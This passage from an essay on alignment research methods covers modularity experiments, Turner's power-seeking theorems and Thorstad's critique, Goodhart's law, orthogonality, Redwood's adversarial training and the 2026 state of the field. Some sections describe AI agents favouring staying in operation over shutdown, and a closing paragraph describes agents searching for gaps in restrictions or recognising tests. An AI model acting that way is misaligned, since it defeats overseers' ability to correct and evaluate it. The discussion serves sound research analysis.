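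Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate blocks, a low-regret agent must remember the distinctions that matter in each block. But the theorem allows the agent to store them all in one tangled memory, so this isn't modularity in Wentworth's sense. Nayebi's comparison of another result to emotion is even looser. That result shows that an agent must track which of several regimes it is in when the right bet depends on the regime, and a plain label in memory would be enough for that.

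None of these theorems models a training process that would enforce its criterion. Nayebi's criterion is easier to connect to machine learning, because training usually reduces an average loss and rarely guarantees competence at every task. Someone applying the theorem would still have to show that the trained agent has low regret on the bets used in the proof, or on tasks that serve the same purpose. Nayebi also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

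### Evolving networks to recognise two patterns

Researchers were looking for pressures that produce modularity well before Wentworth proposed his programme. Biological systems are full of distinct parts, but when engineers evolve circuits or small networks on a computer, by mutating them and keeping the best, the results usually lack them. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that the difference came from the goals. Many changes in natural environments affect only one subproblem.

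In one experiment, Kashtan and Alon used a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns could appear on its left half and others on its right. Networks evolved to report whether both sides had a pattern came out non-modular. When this goal alternated with reporting whether either side had a pattern, the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part to combine the answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal did. Kashtan and Alon reported a similar effect in logic circuits, where, according to Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity*, they switched the goal every 20 generations. They argued that repeated switching drives a population towards a region where good solutions to both goals lie close together, and that this region seems to contain modular networks.

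A team that Wentworth mentored at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to alignment research, tried to reproduce the retina result and mostly failed. Its networks were tangled whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. The team had departed from the original procedure, notably by using a simpler rule for choosing parent networks, and it hadn't yet tried the logic circuits. The failure isn't enough to refute the 2005 result, but it does count against treating varied goals as a general cause of modularity, since a general cause shouldn't depend on how an algorithm picks parents.

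The team had two possible explanations for the failure. The search may have been unable to find the modular solutions, or alternating between the same two goals may have selected tangled networks that were easy to convert from one to the other. If the second explanation is right, the remedy would be to draw from a large set of related goals and never repeat one. "Goals that vary in a modular way" describes both alternating between two goals and drawing from a large set, but the two set-ups could select for different things, which shows why Shimi wanted the environments stated as part of the hypothesis.

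Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used nearly the same retina task but kept the goal fixed and penalised networks for their connections. Networks evolved to be modular only with the penalty. When the researchers later switched the goal once, the modular networks adapted faster. "Without a cost, modules never form," Clune said in the paper's press materials, which was true of these simulations but not in general, because later experiments produced modules by other means. The penalty is also easier to justify for brains, where wiring uses a lot of energy and material, than for bacteria, whose parts communicate through signalling molecules.

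### How to tell whether a network is modular

All these results depend on a way of measuring modularity. Biologists usually use a score called Q, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. They divide the network into modules in whichever way makes the score highest. In a network of two triangles joined by a single line, six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.86. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q is about 0.36.

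Q was designed for graphs, and a neural network's graph doesn't fully show how its parts interact. Two strong connections may cancel each other out, or a neuron may never switch on, so that its connections carry nothing. Wentworth's team therefore wanted to measure the information that parts of a network exchange. Mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one part's activity from another's, doesn't do this, because two parts can share information without communicating. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture and, separately, the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts share information even though neither part affects the other. The team proposed artificially changing the activity of one part and recording how the other responds, but it hadn't decided which changes to make or tested the idea on real networks.

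The team found that one measure could show statistically significant modularity in a network where another showed none. Daniel Filian, who had co-written a paper reporting modularity in modern networks, told the team that repeating the experiments with a different measure had shown no more modularity than chance would produce.

A small test by a reader of the team's posts had the same weakness. The reader trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. Some networks always had to add the digits, x + y. Others had to compute ax + by, with new values of a and b every ten passes through the data, and then x + y for the last ten passes. To measure modularity, the reader changed one digit and recorded how much the network's internal activity changed relative to the size of that activity, expecting much of it to stay the same in a modular network. The average was 0.68 with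 the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each. This drop of about a fifth suggests that varying the goal had some effect. But a network in which everything changed slightly less would score the same as one with two separate halves, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure either.

### Does ordinary training favour modules?

Modern networks are far larger than those of 2005, and they learn by gradient descent. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete trained such a network on a modular task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Plain gradient descent produced a tangled network. Adding noise of a constant size to the neurons didn't help, but adding noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four separate channels.

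Noise can push a network toward modules because a tangled network can let irrelevant inputs into a calculation as long as their effects cancel, and noise disrupts the cancellation. Constant noise acts like the standard penalty on large weights, which doesn't rise when channels mix. Noise that grows with activity acts like a penalty on strong outgoing connections from highly active neurons. When Qian and colleagues added such a penalty directly to the training objective, it produced modules without any noise. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off neurons at random, also produced modules, so some ordinary training already includes a similar pressure.

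The pressure depends on details that a selection theorem would have to specify. It was weaker with types of neuron whose output levels off, and in networks without any nonlinearity the noise generally failed to produce modules. It also needed a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples close together in every dimension, so the number required grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input. If m were 10, two inputs would take about 200 examples and four would take about 40,000. On this estimate, modules would be hardest to learn in tasks with many independent parts, where they would be most useful.

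Engineers can also impose a division into modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) splits a layer into blocks in advance and trains the network to use one block for each input while spreading the work among them. The method doesn't constrain the weights, so the modules are defined by when the network uses them and need not be weakly connected. This may be useful, but it doesn't show what training would do without an imposed division.

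The experiments have identified several pressures that can produce modules, including connection costs and some kinds of noise, but no theorem yet shows when ordinary training will favour modules. Wentworth's team reported that modular solutions to the retina task seemed to have broader optima, as his argument predicted, but it gave no figures, and the networks had fewer than twenty nodes.

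## How other alignment arguments justify their claims

Selection theorems are one of several kinds of argument that Shimi examined in his series. He noticed that people often dismissed the others because they looked nothing like ordinary science. He thought three of them made more sense when compared with theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can solve and how many steps it takes. Researchers in that field have long drawn conclusions from evidence that seems unpromising, including their own failures to prove things.

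### Do most goals favour power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Shimi compared this claim, called the instrumental convergence thesis, to smoothed analysis, which computer scientists use to explain why some algorithms work better than theory predicts.

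The classic case is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within a set of linear constraints. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the running time over the noise. Suppose an algorithm takes 1 second on nearly all inputs and 1,000 seconds on a few isolated ones, and any input has a one-in-a-million chance of being slow once noise is added. The worst case is 1,000 seconds, but the average with noise is about 1.001 seconds because slow inputs are so unlikely.

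Alex Turner and colleagues gave Bostrom's thesis a mathematical form in 2021 by counting goals in a similar way. They describe a goal as a reward for each state of the environment, and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can either stop at A or continue and choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and stopping is best in only two of them. If A is shutdown and the agent could otherwise reach any of 99 final states, staying in operation is best in 99% of the assignments.

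Shimi pointed out that the analogy is reversed in one respect, because users of the simplex algorithm want to avoid its rare cases, while the rare cases here are the goals developers would want. Turner's count shows that such goals are scarce, but not how people or training processes choose among goals. Shimi therefore thought a critic could argue that developers might aim at the scarce goals deliberately, or choose from a smaller set in which those goals are common. He also suggested counting only small rearrangements of the rewards instead of all of them.

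The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) has since made a similar objection in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to commit a crime.

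Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the environment is divided into states. The single shutdown state could be replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If the network has 1,000 final states and the rest of the world still has 99, about 91% of the assignments favour counting sheep. Accepting this result means accepting that there is an easy way to make most agents harmless. One could object that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, but this gives up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely.

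This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that trained agents will be safe. Thorstad expects a capable agent with reasonable training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down. That is also a claim about which goals training produces, and it needs its own evidence.

Turner has changed his mind about part of this work. The 2021 theorems concern optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the best possible behaviour in anything like the real world is impossibly complex. Turner disagreed at the time, but later said that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He also thinks the 2021 paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained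 agent wants, when reward mainly determines how training adjusts the agent.

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a more general result that doesn't require optimal behaviour. It applies to decision procedures that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect what they do. An agent that picks the best of a few randomly sampled plans can be retargetable, but one that always turns left cannot. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. A selection theorem might show whether training produces agents with that structure.

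### Moving targets and blocked proofs

According to Goodhart's law, a measure of what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. For example, a school that tries to maximise exam scores may drill its pupils on past papers and teach them less. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that a small error in specifying an AI's goal can lead to a very different outcome from the one intended.

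One objection to Goodhart's law is that it assumes a measure falls short of a fixed set of true values, when people's values change. Shimi answered this objection with reduction, an idea from computer science. Problem A reduces to problem B if any solution to B would also provide a solution to A. So if A is impossible, B is too, just as a runner who can't finish 5 kilometres won't finish a marathon. Satisfying fixed values seems easier than satisfying changing ones, so if Goodhart's law makes the first hard, the second should be at least as hard.

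Shimi acknowledged that people dispute whether the moving target is harder. It is harder if a method has to handle every way values might change, because fixed values are then a special case. But some kinds of change could make the task easier. If people came to like whatever a system gave them, the system would satisfy their values without aiming at them, though few would call this success. The argument also establishes no more difficulty than the fixed case has, and Goodhart's law describes a tendency rather than an impossibility.

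Shimi compared Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to a different kind of result. The thesis says that competence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable agent could have almost any goal. Bostrom uses it against the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise what people really meant and therefore do it. He replies that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

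In computer science, P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but researchers have proved three barriers, each of which shows that a certain type of argument can't settle the question by itself. One barrier applies to any proof that would still work if every computer could consult the same black box in a single step. P equals NP with some boxes but not with others, so no such proof can settle the question. Anyone reading a new proof can start by asking how it avoids the barriers.

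The orthogonality thesis allows a similar quick check on arguments that AI will be safe by default. An argument that infers safety from the AI's competence alone must be missing something. This check works even if the thesis isn't literally true in every case. Bostrom accepted exceptions, such as goals that an agent needs some minimum competence to have. But the thesis doesn't show that AI will have bad goals, and it rests on philosophical argument, whereas the barriers are theorems.

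Thorstad's discussion of language models is a useful test case. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Those reasons show that it understood the problem, but the orthogonality thesis allows an AI with any goals to have that understanding. Thorstad's further premise is that training on a broad range of material makes badly mistaken goals less likely. That premise gets past the barrier because it concerns training as well as competence, but one conversation is weak evidence for it.

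### Looking for a proposal without trade-offs

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, claimed in 2021 that every proposal for safe AI will involve trade-offs between safety and capability, which he described as dials that someone has to set. More testing before release makes a system safer but uses time and computing power that could go into building the next one. Requiring people to understand and approve an AI's plans slows it down. Denying it money or unrestricted internet access limits both the harm and the good it can do.

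Shimi thought a list of examples was a poor way to show that something is unavoidable, since the author may have picked the ones that fit. But he noticed that Byrnes had listed places where a trade-off could arise in any proposal, rather than particular proposals that had one. The missing step was to show that every proposal must face at least some of these trade-offs. This doesn't follow from the meanings of "safety" and "capability" alone. Shimi associated safety with the worst case and capability with the average or best case, and a system could in principle do well in all three.

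Shimi borrowed a method from the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who had collected a hundred impossibility proofs about systems of communicating computers. Lynch advised alternating between trying to prove that a task is impossible and trying to find a way to do it. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm, and a gap in the proof may suggest an algorithm that works. She said her own intuitions about whether a task was possible had been wrong about half the time.

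A counterexample to Byrnes's claim would be a proposal that everyone agreed left nothing more to do for safety. Someone might suggest an AI with a mathematical proof that it is safe, making further testing pointless. A defender of Byrnes could reply that the proof makes assumptions about the world, and that checking these takes time. The critic would then need a proposal whose assumptions require no checking. Each failed attempt makes the claim more plausible, particularly if it fails for a reason that applies to other proposals. But Shimi saw no hope of proving the claim in the near future, because nobody could define its terms precisely enough.

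Byrnes concluded that when a proposal has a dial, researchers should ask how much is lost by choosing the safe setting, rather than reject the proposal outright. This loss is known as the alignment tax. Koen Holtman objected in the comments that the dial with the lowest tax isn't necessarily the best for society, because outsiders also need to be able to check and enforce its setting. Byrnes agreed that this mattered, but thought the size of the tax did too, since more people will evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%.

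### Knowledge of what cannot work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, often says that his critics lack a deep understanding of the problem. In *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, Shimi tries to work out what Yudkowsky means, largely from quotations, without criticising his view.

In Shimi's reading, shallow knowledge means knowing a trend but not its causes. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, held for decades while human engineers designed the chips. If AI systems that think much faster take over the design, we have little reason to expect the same pace. Someone who knows only the trend can't tell when it will break. Deep knowledge concerns the causes, and its main use is to rule things out. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without seeing the blueprints, because thermodynamics excludes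 all such machines. Yudkowsky dismisses many alignment proposals in this way, without predicting exactly how AI will develop.

Critics ask how anyone can tell that they have such knowledge. Shimi thought Yudkowsky's test was compression, meaning that a few simple principles should be enough to rederive most of what people already know about a subject. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity with little new data by asking what form a law of physics ought to take. Yudkowsky thinks this matters because scientists need most of their evidence just to find a hypothesis worth testing. If a million hypotheses are equally likely at first, evidence has to multiply the odds of the right one by about 110,000 to raise its probability to 10%, but only by another 36 to raise it from there to 80%.

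Yudkowsky's opponents wanted a better check than compression. The economist Robin Hanson asked him to connect his abstractions to the historical record. Ngo pointed out that people easily overrate a theory that fits existing data beautifully, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. A reader of Shimi's post complained that Yudkowsky's position amounted to "Trust me." In a reply in the same discussion, someone conceded that Einstein had used experimental data and ordinary scientific methods, but maintained that he must have eliminated a great many possibilities first.

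That seems true of Einstein, but it doesn't help much in identifying the next Einstein. Yudkowsky himself has warned that armchair reasoning has famously failed in other cases. A physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine relies on a theory that has passed a vast number of tests, whereas Yudkowsky's principles about intelligence have no comparable record.

### Experiments with stand-ins

The alignment organisation Redwood Research took a more experimental approach, which Shimi described after talking to its co-founder Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris started from techniques that might make a very capable AI safe, whereas Shimi had expected researchers to start from a task, such as teaching an AI not to kill, or a danger, such as deception. One such technique was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the system misbehave and an overseer judges the responses.

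In 2021 nobody could build an adversary or an overseer good enough for such an AI, so the researchers replaced the missing parts with people, simpler programs or existing models, and chose an easier task if necessary. If the simplified version fails, they may have found a difficulty that greater capability won't remove. In an experiment on another technique, in which two debaters argue before a judge, people played all the parts, and the dishonest side found a strategy that the honest side struggled to answer. If the simplified version works, the researchers get practice building part of the real system.

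Shimi found it hard to say how this strategy could fail, because its purpose is to build skill and familiarity rather than to prove that a technique is safe. He thought an experiment that was too easy or too hard would still be informative and help researchers choose a better one. But a stand-in for a stronger AI can mislead them about which difficulties matter. Human adversaries may miss attacks that the AI would find, and human judges may make mistakes that it would not. Researchers might then spend years perfecting a technique for the wrong problem, while each experiment seemed informative.

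### Methods and the conditions they need

In 2022, Shimi turned from individual arguments to the conditions under which methods work. He spent two months studying the history and philosophy of science and wrote up the results in the sequence *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*. In his essay on Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend, he argued that a method needs to fit its field. He gave the example of physicists, who tend to assume that an unknown function will be a simple one, such as a constant or an exponential. This usually works for them, but the functions behind social processes or advanced machine learning can be much more complicated. He concluded that physicists owe some of their success to having easier problems.

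Shimi (2022) gave the fullest list of such conditions in June. His *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* named six assumptions that researchers in other fields can often make but that he thought might fail in alignment.

| Assumption | What it means | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The forces involved have known limits, like the load on a bridge | Nobody knows a useful limit on how capable AI could become |
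| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | The AI systems that worry them most don't exist yet |
| Iteration | They can try something, see it fail and try again | One failure could be catastrophic |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averages over present behaviour predict future behaviour | A powerful AI could make very unlikely situations common |
| Closedness | They can study the system apart from its surroundings | The AI could exploit whatever they left out |
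| Newtonian reactions | Interventions have straightforward effects | The AI could reach the same result by another route |

Other fields face some of these problems too. Geologists can't observe the distant past directly, and attackers can extract secrets from a computer by measuring its power consumption, which a formal model of its security may leave out. Shimi thought alignment was unusual in facing all six at once, and that they made each other worse. For example, researchers who can't study more advanced AI directly might wait until it exists, but this is dangerous if their first attempt has to succeed.

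In September, Shimi's team at Conjecture reported on interviews with a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth. The researchers most often struggled to run experiments, formalise intuitions, unify separate insights and prove theorems. Shimi and colleagues argued that none of these activities is strictly necessary for producing knowledge. Michael Faraday discovered principles of electromagnetism using experiments and drawings instead of equations, and computer scientists have gathered evidence that P and NP differ without a proof. This argument has some bearing on selection theorems, which depend heavily on formalising and proving. But Faraday could do without equations partly because he had magnets and wires to experiment on, an advantage alignment researchers lacked.

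### How much has changed by 2026?

Some readers doubted that alignment was so different from other research. An experimental neuroscientist commented on the first post in Shimi's series that neuroscientists often don't know the right questions either. They fumble, taking inspiration from philosophy, simple models or results that seem elegant, and argue about whether any of it explains the brain. Shimi agreed that most sciences use many more methods than the textbook one, but replied that neuroscientists at least have brains to examine. He compared alignment to trying to cure a human brain disease with access only to the brains of very distant evolutionary ancestors.

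The comparison fits less well in December 2026. Researchers can now study highly capable AI agents directly, and developers have documented cases of their agents misbehaving. These agents are much closer to the systems Shimi had in mind than the language models of 2021 were. Thorstad plays down the known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal partly because many involve very simple systems, such as an agent trained to open chests that learned to collect keys instead. Misbehaviour in capable agents is harder to discount on those grounds, though it need not come from a mistaken goal.

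Direct access has therefore improved a great deal, which makes several of the arguments in Shimi's series easier to test. Researchers following Redwood's approach can use AI systems in roles that once needed human stand-ins. People who disagree about Turner's theorems can examine what trained agents actually pursue, instead of counting the goals they might have had. Yudkowsky's critics can ask him which behaviour his principles rule out in existing agents.

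Iteration has improved less. Developers can correct an agent and try again after a recoverable failure, much as the Apollo engineers corrected engines and metal parts that failed in testing. This works as long as failures are recoverable, but a much stronger system's failures may not be, even if earlier ones were.

The assumption about averages remains the weakest of the three. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, because it occasionally stumbles on a gap in its restrictions. A stronger agent might search for such gaps, or recognise when it was being tested. Researchers could then predict little about the stronger agent from the measured rate, even if they had measured it perfectly. They can now compare increasingly capable systems and check whether each one behaves as they would have predicted from the earlier ones, which they could hardly do in 2021. But to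 apply the pattern to the next system, they still need a reason to think the pattern's causes will stay the same.
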